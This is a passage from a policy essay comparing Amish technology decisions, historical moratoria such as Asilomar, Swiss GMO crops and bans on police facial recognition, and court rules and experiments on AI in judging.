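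Very few Amish people seem to use AI so far. Marcus Yoder, a historian at a local heritage centre, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That is fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. German's report follows one family of early adopters, so it is weak evidence of what most churches will decide.

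Those decisions will probably differ widely, because about 2,600 Amish churches each decide separately. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, mobile phones were already common in 2015. The Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York will not speak into a telephone, so they ask their neighbours to make calls for them.

### What a state or school district lacks

Pauling and Phillips quote Kraybill and his co-authors as saying that the Amish have had moderate success in controlling technology, "but only because it has been a collective project". Larger societies have only some of the conditions that make such a project possible.

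| Condition | Amish church | School district | National government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | Sixteen to twenty households that know one another | A single school may come close, but a big city system does not | No |
| Shared standards | A common faith and a promise to obey the rules | Agreement that pupils should learn, but often not on how | Few |
| Exit | Young people can decline baptism, and families can move to another settlement | Some families can move or pay for a private school | Emigration, at great cost |
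| Sanctions | Church discipline, excommunication and shunning | Power over staff and pupils, but little over homes | Fines and courts |
| Others who test first | The rest of American society | Other districts | Other countries |
| Outside support | Hospitals, roads and national defence | State funding and public services | Very little for a large country |

Being able to leave matters partly because it settles disagreements. Ems, drawing on earlier research, describes a settlement in northern Indiana that argued over kerosene refrigerators in the 1980s. Most members wanted them, but some church leaders did not. Many churches adopted the refrigerators, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group left to form a stricter community in southern Michigan. Hoover expects "a big split" among the Lancaster Amish over smartphones. Members of an Amish church therefore agree partly because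 dissenters leave. Parents who disagree about AI marking cannot split a school system so easily.

Support from the society around them makes it easier for the Amish to refuse technology. They go to modern hospitals for cancer treatment, and the Old Order Amish are protected by a country whose armed forces they forbid members to join. When they hire a car, they depend on a neighbour who owns one. A whole country that refused to develop medical technology could not rely on its neighbours to treat its patients in quite the same way. A school district is in a better position because it can refuse AI marking and still benefit from AI in the local hospital.

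Professions may be better suited to the method than governments. In Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman asks whether academics could hold an Amish-style discussion about AI. Google's NotebookLM summarized research well enough that he would have given reasonably high marks to a graduate student who used it for a literature review, but he feared that students who relied on it might never learn to read and combine sources themselves. An academic department is small and has a common purpose, so its members could try a tool for a term and then decide together whether to keep it. They would still have to hold themselves to the decision, and Kelly thinks the wider society is good at trying things but bad at giving them up as a group.

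### What members give up

Restrictions can be expensive. Amos and his five Amish co-owners ran a large retail business without a proper inventory system and lost $200,000 because they set prices too low. They then installed a computerised system with its internet access disabled, though Amos was not sure it was the right religious choice.

Other burdens fall on people who have little say in the rules. Richland Source interviewed Eli Yoder, who left the Old Order Amish at 18 after church leaders refused to baptise him because he had ridden a bicycle. Ems, who admires much in the Amish approach, also mentions limited medicine, strict gender roles and the devastating effects of shunning.

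Amish children normally leave school after eighth grade, when they are about 14. The Amish have resisted longer schooling since at least 1937, when more than 3,000 Amish and Mennonites signed a petition against a Pennsylvania law that raised the leaving age from 14 to 15. The issue reached the Supreme Court in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and a court had fined three fathers five dollars each for keeping their children at home after eighth grade. The Supreme Court held that the state had violated the families' religious freedom. It thought that one or two more years of high school would threaten the Amish way of life and add little to the practical training the children received at home.

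Justice William O. Douglas partly dissented because the Court had considered mainly the parents' wishes. He wrote that a child might want to become a pianist or an astronaut and should have a chance to be heard. His objection is relevant to any policy that shields schools from AI. The ruling gives little support to such policies. It lets a religious minority refuse something the state requires, which is very different from letting the state withhold a technology from everyone.

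Wetmore told Quartz that about 75% of Amish children chose to join the church when sociologists studied them in the 1960s and 1970s, and that the figure had since risen to 95%. Young people may explore outside life before baptism, and those who never join can still visit their families freely, so the high figure is some evidence of consent. But it does not prove that everyone who joins prefers Amish life, because a young adult with eight years of schooling has fewer ways to earn a living elsewhere.

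### Whether the method can keep up with AI

In *Learning from the Amish*, the Harvard philosopher Risse (2023) argues that technology should be almost as central to ordinary politics as it is to Amish life. He points out that companies usually decide which technologies spread and treat people as consumers rather than citizens, although those technologies shape what kind of community is possible. In the book containing the chapter, *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, he proposes a political process in which innovations must meet a "high burden of proof" that they will sustain human life as people have built it. He wants broad public approval, nationally and internationally.

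Risse's proposal is stricter than Amish practice in requiring proof that a technology is safe before people try it. Amish churches often let a few members try a technology without such proof. A government that demanded proof first would not learn from trials like these.

The speed of AI development is another difficulty. In *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (Front Porch Republic, 2026), the historian Dixie Dillon Lane doubts that any community can judge each new form of AI separately. She argues that there are too many decisions and too little information, and that most people will eventually give up. She also suggests that companies will invent new products faster than a group can discuss them.

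The Amish experience with mobile phones supports her. Builders began using them in the early 1990s, and in January 2026 Hoover said that Lancaster's leaders were still working out what to do about smartphones. In that time, people had gone from using phones for calls to also using them to take photos, watch films and shop. Ems warned in 2014 that the Amish way of making rules suits tools with few functions and might need revision for devices with many. She suggested that churches rely more on teaching people to use such devices well.

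Lane's own answer is to judge whole categories of technology first. Once the Amish had ruled out owning and driving cars, they could consider when to ride in one, without reopening the question if someone proposed buying a Tesla. A school could likewise decide whether AI should generally have a significant influence in the classroom, then allow carefully chosen exceptions. New York's rule for younger pupils already works roughly this way.

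A category is useful only if people can tell what belongs in it. Cars have been easy to recognise for more than a century, but AI is harder to identify. Companies now build it into word processors and search engines, and Lewis Wengerd reached it with an ordinary phone call. A school would do better to define the category by the work it wants people to do. If it decided that a teacher must read and mark every essay, it would not have to reconsider its rule whenever a company released a new model.

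## What past technology moratoria achieved

Governments and professions have sometimes halted a technology while they decided what to do about it, though a government cannot shun people for using a forbidden tool, as an Amish church can. Four well-documented halts differed greatly in who declared them, which activities they covered, who had work to do while they lasted, and what date or condition ended them.

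| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Swiss modified crops, 2005 | Police facial recognition, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declared it | A committee of scientists | The US government | Swiss voters | City councils |
| What it covered | Two kinds of experiment | Federal money for making certain viruses more dangerous | Commercial growing | Use by police and other city departments |
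| Work to do meanwhile | Assess the hazards and design safeguards | Weigh risks and benefits, then write a funding policy | Research, and later a new law | None built in |
| Planned end | A conference early the next year | The new policy | Five years | None |

The measures in the last column are use bans rather than moratoria, since they had no end date. The table includes them because several cities repealed or loosened them within a few years.

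### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. At Stanford, the biochemist Paul Berg and his student Janet Mertz were working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Mertz planned to copy its genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist called Berg to warn that the bacteria might spread cancer genes to people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1972 Mertz discovered that a newly isolated enzyme left "sticky" ends when it cut DNA, which made splicing much easier. By the following year other researchers were using the enzyme to put new combinations of genes into bacteria, so one laboratory holding back no longer made much difference.

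In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the committee asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint advisers to write guidelines. It also called an international meeting for early 1975, so the pause started with a task and a rough end date.

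About 150 scientists met that February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They had very little evidence about the dangers, and Fredrickson points out that only the forbidden experiments could supply it. They could not learn how risky the work was by waiting, but they had time to make it safer. The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One group stayed up late designing a safer virus and had a written plan by morning. On the last day an overwhelming majority agreed that research should resume with safeguards, and only four or five people voted against the final statement.

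The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they needed air locks and had to shower on the way out. Some experiments remained off limits, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous germs. The rules were to start strict and change as people learned more.

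NIH's advisers adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference, and full guidelines followed in 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that NIH paid for the vast majority of this research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Congress never passed a law regulating the research. NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, once experience suggested that the dangers were small.

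Scientists seem to have observed the recombinant DNA pause very well. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) says that everyone complied, although many disliked it. They followed the later guidelines less faithfully. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a San Francisco laboratory that copied rat insulin genes in early 1977 using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. Its scientists kept studying the results after discovering the breach, and destroyed them only later. Genentech legally avoided the guidelines by building an insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking one from living tissue.

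Berg reports that hundreds of millions of experiments since then have caused no documented harm to public health. The pause therefore guarded against a danger that barely existed, though nobody could have known that in 1974. It also seems to have done little harm to research. The National Library of Medicine says it slowed progress briefly, and these histories contain no estimate of the loss. The stricter rules that followed hindered researchers more. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, for example, took his gene-copying experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory to avoid delay.

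### What Asilomar left aside

The scientists at Asilomar agreed partly because they kept the agenda narrow. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and the military uses of the technique. Yi adds that the organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but did not. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. Participants received copies but never formally discussed it. Commercial interests also received little attention. Most people in the field did not yet know that Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause.

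Berg replied to such criticism that those other problems were still far off, while laboratories were already planning potentially dangerous experiments. But he also thought the Asilomar model would fail in disputes over matters such as embryonic stem cells, where people disagree about ethics or religion and have money at stake. *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, is harsher, arguing that letting scientists govern themselves may have won public acquiescence for a while but eventually bred distrust.

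The distrust appeared quickly in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this research. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the city council imposed its own three-month moratorium in the summer of 1976 and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. The board acted as a kind of citizens' court. It wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", but decided that the "philosophical issues" were outside its job. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health monitoring. The city then banned only the work that needed the highest level of containment.

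David Baltimore complained that Cambridge now prohibited experiments that NIH allowed. But a few years later, biotechnology companies began to move there, partly because the rules were settled. NIH's guidelines did not bind private firms, so local rules mattered more to them. Genetics Institute gave up on neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, after residents objected to its plans. Biogen accepted inspections and fees in Cambridge and objected only to a full annual review of its permit, because the city could then have closed a plant on which the company had spent millions.

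Cambridge came closer than Asilomar to what advocates of shielding want, because people outside the profession examined the technology before their city accepted it. But the prospect of economic benefits, as well as good arguments, won residents over. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor who had led the opposition, welcomed the companies once they promised jobs and tax revenue to a city that had lost many of its factories.

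### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the disputed experiments make a virus deadlier or help it spread. In 2012 two teams made headlines with bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that flu researchers then stopped such work for a year. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS and MERS. CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research* says officials intended to use the time to assess the risks and benefits and then write a policy.

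The US government took three years to replace its gain-of-function funding pause with a review policy. A federal advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function studies were risky enough to need extra oversight. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause that December, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. Some experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* said the framework left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

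ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the federal office that ran the new system, lists only four projects reviewed while the framework was active. Two had won funding before the pause and then had to spend the money on safer work, so they lost at least three years on the original experiments. The total may be low because few scientists wanted to do dangerous work, or because officials did not refer enough of it for review.

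The second explanation has some support. A small NIH committee advised on which proposals the pause covered, and U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes the committee's dispute over work in China. The committee decided the experiments did not meet the pause's definition. Some of the hybrid viruses later made mice with human genes sicker, and critics said the definition should have applied. U.S. Right to Know campaigns on the issue, but it raises a real difficulty, because officials had to judge what an experiment would do to a virus before anyone had carried it out.

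Other evidence of evasion is thin. Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021) repeats one unnamed NIH official's impression, from a Vanity Fair interview, that "everyone's gone wink-wink" and done the research anyway. In any case, the settlement did not last. In May 2025 a presidential order required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again until officials had written a new policy.

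### Switzerland's moratorium on modified crops

In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. The Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* reports that Parliament last extended the moratorium in June 2025, until the end of 2030. Scientists may still run field trials, and shops may sell approved modified food and animal feed.

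The Swiss government has given a different reason for nearly every extension of its GMO moratorium. The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) asked for three more years to develop the science. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* shows that by 2015 the government wanted time to plan separate growing regions and protect consumers' freedom of choice. Attention then moved to newer methods that edit a plant's own genes, and Parliament told the government to propose rules for them by mid-2024. The government missed that deadline, and Swissinfo reported that it planned to present a bill in early 2026. The latest extension avoids a gap in the law in the meantime. The lower house first considered two more years, but the government asked for five, and Swissinfo recorded a vote of 153 to 42 in favour.

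A Swiss national research programme that ended in 2012 found no harm to health or the environment from genetic engineering itself. It also expected the modified crops then on sale to bring Swiss farmers only modest gains. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway. Politicians in the upper house who wanted to exempt newer methods later complained of a "complete innovation blockade", according to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*. If the programme was right, the moratorium cost farmers little in its early years. The cost may be higher now if, as those politicians argued, gene-edited crops would let farmers use fewer chemicals.

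This moratorium may have given many Swiss people what they wanted, if they dislike modified crops for reasons that no safety study addresses. But because it is repeatedly extended as a temporary measure, no one has to defend a permanent ban. Farmers and seed companies also cannot plan, because the rule is always about to expire.

### City bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition, according to Mehrotra's (2019) *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*. The ban changed little for the police at first, because they had tested the technology between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it, as TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition* noted. Businesses and residents could still use facial recognition, and the police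 could still use footage from private cameras, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. The Washington Post later found that San Francisco officers had asked other police forces to run searches for them. In March 2024, the city's voters passed Proposition E, which loosened the limits on police surveillance technology.

The New Orleans council banned facial recognition in December 2020, after the police admitted that they had hidden their use of it for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy group. The ban also covered results that the police obtained from others. The council reversed the ban in 2022, when the city had the highest murder rate in the country. Security Journal Americas' *Facial recognition ban reversed by New Orleans City Council* says that the new ordinance let officers use the technology in criminal investigations under certain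 conditions, including that they not use it as a surveillance tool.

Some officers did so anyway, through a private organisation called Project NOLA. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition* (Stanley, 2026) describes its network of about 5,000 cameras. The newer ones can recognise passers-by and send an alert when someone on a watch list appears. Project NOLA had no contract with the police department, and officers reached it through their personal phones. This went on in secret for two years and contributed to dozens of arrests. The department said it had paused the arrangement in spring 2025, but emails show officers were still sending photos that November. When a researcher complained, the department replied that sending a photo did not count as using facial recognition.

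Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes live facial recognition. He thinks the practice probably continued into 2026 but has no proof. In 2025 the council considered a new law to permit it but did not pass one, so the police have been working around a rule that is still in force.

These bans taught people little about whether the technology reduces crime. EPIC and its allies argued in 2022 that nobody had demonstrated any effect, while the city's leaders pointed to the murders, and no study was under way to settle the question. The halt did leave some legal limits behind. EPIC's *Project Dystopia* lists six states, from Maine to Utah, that forbid indiscriminate scanning of crowds. Many places now seem to be settling on a narrower rule, which lets police search for a suspect's face but not watch everybody's.

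### Why some pauses ended in workable rules

The recombinant DNA pause had several advantages that the others at least partly lacked. Few people could do the experiments, and most of them knew one another. The experiments required special laboratories, which colleagues and inspectors could see. NIH paid for most of the work. And the scientists had agreed on a question they could make progress on within months, namely how to do these experiments without letting anything escape.

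The gain-of-function pause also involved few laboratories and a powerful funder, and it too ended in a rule. Its weakness was its definition, which left officials and critics arguing about what the pause covered. Switzerland can enforce its moratorium on modified crops indefinitely, because a field of maize is easy to see and nobody may market a modified crop without a federal licence. But the question kept changing, so no finding could end the moratorium. Moratoria on facial recognition had almost none of these advantages, because the technology is software that many organisations own, and a city that refuses to buy it cannot stop an officer from asking someone else to run a search.

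It also matters who suffers during a halt. The biologists at Asilomar badly wanted to return to work and could do so only by writing rules that others would accept. Swiss politicians were under no such pressure, because few voters missed the crops. In New Orleans, rising crime pushed the council towards repeal before anyone had gathered evidence.

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Asilomar may also get more credit than it deserves, because the danger turned out to be small. If an engineered germ had escaped in 1976, people would probably remember the conference as scientists excusing their own research. Asilomar's success is better evidence that a profession can organise a pause than that its members will judge the risk correctly.

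### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Recombinant DNA was a new technique used in a handful of laboratories when the scientists paused. Generative AI is already in general use, so a moratorium on it would have to break existing habits. It is also cheap or free and available on personal phones, so funders could not stop a clerk from pasting a document into a chatbot at home by withdrawing a grant.

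Police facial recognition is therefore the closest of the four cases to a halt on AI in schools or courts. The officers in New Orleans could use the technology without the city buying anything, and teachers, court clerks and pupils can use AI in the same way. The problem is hardest for school moratoria, because much of the work takes place at home. A halt is easier to maintain where an official act requires equipment that the authorities control, such as voting machines, which a government can withdraw and lock in a warehouse.

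AI in social domains also raises different kinds of questions from those at Asilomar. Biologists could agree that bacteria should not escape, whatever they thought about genetic engineering, but parents and teachers may not agree on what a pupil loses by writing with a chatbot, or whether the loss matters. Berg's doubts about reusing his model apply here. Switzerland is an example of how long a temporary rule can last when the underlying disagreement is about values.

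A city could still use part of the method by choosing a smaller question. In a year, a school system could find out whether pupils who draft essays with a chatbot end up writing worse without one, though not whether AI is good for children. It would need to run a trial, as Switzerland allowed during its moratorium. It would also have to say beforehand what result would end the halt, or the study may make as little difference as the Swiss one did.

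## Courts: decisions reserved for human judges

Courts can restrict AI more easily than schools can, because a court controls its own procedure and a higher court can overturn a ruling that breaks the rules. Most rules that lawmakers and courts have written so far allow AI tools but reserve the decision itself for a human judge. But AI can influence a case long before anyone rules on it, so the value of reserving the decision depends partly on what else the rules restrict.

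### Where AI can enter a case

Lawyers and people without lawyers use AI to write their court filings. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Italy* (2026) describes a brief submitted to a court in Florence that cited Supreme Court precedents ChatGPT had invented. The court found no bad faith. Six months later, a court in Latina found bad faith or gross negligence in a case involving briefs drafted largely with AI. A lawyer can also consult a chatbot while arguing in court, and either side may offer evidence that AI has produced or altered.

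Judges and their staff use AI for research and drafting, where a mistake can end up in a ruling. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026), India's Supreme Court found that an order by the country's company law tribunal cited six invented judgments. Some American courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. An AI system could also make the ruling itself.

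The table compares how three rules and the European Union's AI Act treat each of these points.

| Where AI enters | Italy's Article 15 | India's draft regulations | Judge Rosenstengel's order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | Not covered | Open, if the party declares it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Argument in court | Not covered | No specific rule | Closed | Not covered |
| Evidence | The judge must assess it | Open, if the party discloses it | Not covered | Tools that help a judge assess facts are high-risk |
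| Judges' research and drafting | Open, with authorised tools | Open, with approval | Not covered | Open, but high-risk |
| Risk scores | No specific ban | Closed | Not covered | Closed if a prediction of crime rests only on profiling |
| Ruling | Reserved for the judge | Reserved for the judge | Not covered | Reserved for a human, but only in the preamble |

### Italy: the judge decides, with help

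Italy's Law 132/2025 took effect on 10 October 2025. Article 15 reserves for the judge every decision about what the law means, how it applies, what the facts and evidence show and what order to make. AI may support court administration (Orrick, *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law*, 2025). Until the EU's AI Act fully applies, the Ministry of Justice decides which AI tools the ordinary courts may try or use.

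In practice, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, judges may use authorised tools to research the law, summarise published decisions and draft templates for simple matters. They may not use unauthorised general-purpose systems for strictly judicial work or upload case documents to outside platforms. Software also assigns criminal cases to judges in Milan, using rules the court has set.

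Several Italian courts have developed tools that predict how a case will end. A project that began in 2019 with the courts of Genoa and Pisa analyses past judgments so that judges can check whether a new decision is consistent with them. In Brescia, users choose a type of case and the system predicts the outcome from earlier rulings.

These tools appear compatible with Article 15, because the judge still decides. They can also help litigants, who have good reason to expect similar cases to have similar outcomes. But disagreeing with a prediction takes more work than agreeing with it, because the judge has to work out why the case is different. Busy judges might therefore approve predictions without properly reviewing them. Article 15 reserves the decision for the judge, but it does not require the judge to form a view before seeing the tool's prediction.

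### India: a ban on risk scores, but not on sentencing advice

On 3 June 2026, India's Supreme Court published a much more detailed set of rules for comment, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*. Regulation 20 would forbid courts to reach any judgment, order or finding through AI alone. It would also ban risk scoring for any purpose, including deciding on bail, predicting reoffending or judging whether a witness is credible. Nobody would have the power to relax these bans.

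The draft treats sentencing differently. An AI system may produce an opinion on a sentence if a human reviews it and the judge evaluates the question independently. Another clause forbids using AI to infer anyone's future behaviour. So an AI system could presumably show a judge what sentences others received for a similar theft, but not estimate how likely this thief is to steal again. This distinction is sensible because comparing sentences is mainly a way to check whether the court treats people equally, whereas a risk score can keep someone in jail because of what similar people did.

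Other parts of the draft encourage courts to use AI. Regulation 16 creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and anyone who restricts a tool must give written reasons. This reverses the Amish rule, which puts the burden of proof on those who want change. Officials must take reasonable care to check AI output, but Regulation 8 lets the responsible officer skip the check by recording a reason. In an overloaded court, officers might often cite the caseload.

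The draft also requires each high court to keep a manual alternative ready in case an AI tool fails, and to test that alternative periodically. This would make AI easier to remove later. Courts could test new tools before using them, but the results could not influence any real case. Such tests would reveal invented citations, but much less about how judges behave after relying on a tool for two years.

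India's rules were still a draft in late November 2026, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran. The comment period ended on 15 July. That month an association of Supreme Court lawyers urged caution about using AI in the judicial system, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). Even after adoption, the rules would apply in each high court's area only once that court's chief justice set a date.

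### Illinois: no chatbots during argument

On 30 November 2026, Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in southern Illinois, banned AI from a different part of the process. At a hearing in an employment case earlier that month, a lawyer had typed nearly all her questions into his phone and read out the answers. She told him to argue the case himself, but he carried on (Wilkins 2026, *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone Right in the Court*).

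Rosenstengel wrote that the lawyer had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI" without checking the results. She did not punish him, but she changed her courtroom's guidelines to bar lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI while presenting an argument or during a trial. The lawyer said he had used AI responsibly (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*).

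This ban on using AI in court is easy to enforce because a judge can see someone reading from a phone. It also protects the judge's ability to test a lawyer's argument. Judges ask questions partly to find out whether an argument holds up, and a lawyer who depends on a chatbot for answers cannot show that they understand the case. The order does not stop anyone from preparing with AI beforehand.

The ban is harder to justify for people without lawyers. A tenant facing a landlord's lawyer may have nobody else to ask what a legal term means. Rosenstengel could have let such people look up terms or find documents while still requiring them to speak for themselves.

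### Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets AI help judges research facts and law and apply the law to a case, but classifies such systems as high-risk. Their makers must manage the risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are exempt from these duties. The preamble says that a human must make the final decision, and anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The Act also bans software that relies solely on a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

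The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Postponement leaves Italian courts relying for longer on the ministry's interim authorisations.

American federal courts have no common rule on AI. In August 2025 their rule-makers published a proposal, Rule 707, that would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the reliability test that applies to experts. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the wider effort to write AI rules has stalled and that officials are close to shelving it. They face complaints about the burden on lawyers, disagreement over how to define AI, and technology that changes faster than they can make rules. Judges such as Rosenstengel therefore write their own policies, and a lawyer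 may need to check a different one in each courtroom.

### What American judges already do

Many federal judges use AI themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a short survey led from Northwestern University. In December 2025, the researchers emailed it to a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 replied. The sample was drawn in proportion to the number of judges in each of four types of court.

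More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, which 30% reported. Respondents used tools built for lawyers more often than general chatbots.

| Policy in the judge's chambers | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Permits AI, or permits and encourages it | About one in three |
| Has no official policy | 24.1% |
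| Formally prohibits AI | 20.4% |
| Discourages AI without prohibiting it | 17.6% |

Among the judges, 45.5% said that court administrators had not offered them any AI training. Of those who were offered it, three in four attended.

Only 22% of the judges surveyed replied, so the 60% figure is very uncertain. Even if those who replied were typical, it would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. They may not have been typical, because judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, and judges who use it quietly may have been less likely to. About 69 of the 502 judges reported using AI. If none of the judges who didn't reply used it, the true share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share could be well below or above 60%. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions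 about appeals courts.

The survey is also a year old, so use has probably grown. Still, it shows that some chambers were using AI before they had a policy on it. Even when a rule reserves the ruling for a judge, litigants can't tell from the rule whether the judge read their brief or an AI summary of it.

### Whether people think an AI judge is fair

In the survey discussed earlier, American adults strongly disliked the idea of AI setting criminal sentences without human review. Experiments can test whether they object to the machine itself or to something that usually comes with it.

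In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,822 people. Participants read about a legal case that either a human or an algorithm would decide. They recognised that the algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted the human more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases.

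In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found a similar gap and ways to narrow it. They varied whether the judge was human, whether the litigant got a hearing and whether people could understand the decision. Participants rated an AI judge as fairer if it held a hearing and gave an understandable decision. An AI judge that did both was rated about as fair as a human judge who did neither. Participants preferred human judges more because they expected a human to be accurate and thorough than because they felt only a human could listen.

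If so, the objection may weaken as people see AI systems decide cases accurately. But participants in both studies read about imaginary judges and had nothing at stake. Neither study tested a working AI system, and someone who has just lost custody of a child because of an AI's ruling may react very differently from someone reading about such a case.

### How AI and human judges apply the law

Two experiments compared AI models with human judges. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated appeal by a man convicted of war crimes. In an earlier study, 31 American federal judges had decided the same case. The researchers varied how sympathetic the man seemed, which was legally irrelevant, and whether precedent supported his conviction.

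In Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025), the human judges were influenced by sympathy and paid little attention to precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent and was not influenced by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried different instructions to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked. They conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning that it applies legal rules without regard to who benefits.

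In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they repeated the exercise with GPT-5, released in 2025, using a case that 61 federal judges had decided. The question was which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no clear effect on either.

Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The results still undermine the idea that human judges are needed because AI cannot apply the law. But they don't show whether people want the law applied strictly. Some laws set a flexible standard, such as which state has the closest connection to a dispute, so that judges can use discretion. When a judge departs from the textbook answer, these experiments can't show whether the judge made a mistake or saw something the textbook left out.

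They also gave judges and models a prepared file. In real cases, witnesses lie, documents go missing and each side tries to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A lawyer with access to the same model as the court could test hundreds of versions of an argument and submit the one that wins most often, which is a more thorough rehearsal than anyone can do for a human judge.

### Why the judge should be human

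One reason to keep human judges is that someone must answer for the decision, although an appeals court could overturn an AI ruling as it can a human one. Another reason is that a country's judges decide separately, so a government that wants different rulings has to persuade, replace or frighten many of them. If one AI system decided every case, whoever controlled it could change the outcome of thousands of cases with a single update. An accidental error would affect just as many. This is a strong argument against replacing the whole judiciary, but a weaker one against an AI system that handles parking fines under a judge's supervision.

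Judges also have to give reasons. AI systems can write fluent ones, but those may not describe what actually produced the result. The same is true of people, who often decide first and justify the decision afterwards. But a human judge who publishes a reason comes under pressure from colleagues and lawyers to apply it in the next case, even if it helps someone the judge dislikes. Outsiders could check an AI system for similar consistency if they were able to rerun it on comparable cases. India's draft would make that difficult, because it requires courts to audit their AI systems in-house.

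Mercy is harder to transfer to a machine. Programmers could tell an AI system to reduce sentences for remorse or a difficult childhood, but that would become another rule that defendants can learn to satisfy. A judge who shows mercy decides that the usual rule would be too harsh for a particular person. Defenders of AI can reply that judges show mercy unevenly and may show more of it to defendants who resemble them.

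Another reason is equality between the judge and the person judged. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy those who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment. A human judge can be arrested, sued or imprisoned, and knows what losing years to prison would mean. This objection to AI judges does not depend on how well they decide, so better models cannot remove it. It matters most for criminal punishment and very little for a dispute between two companies over an invoice.

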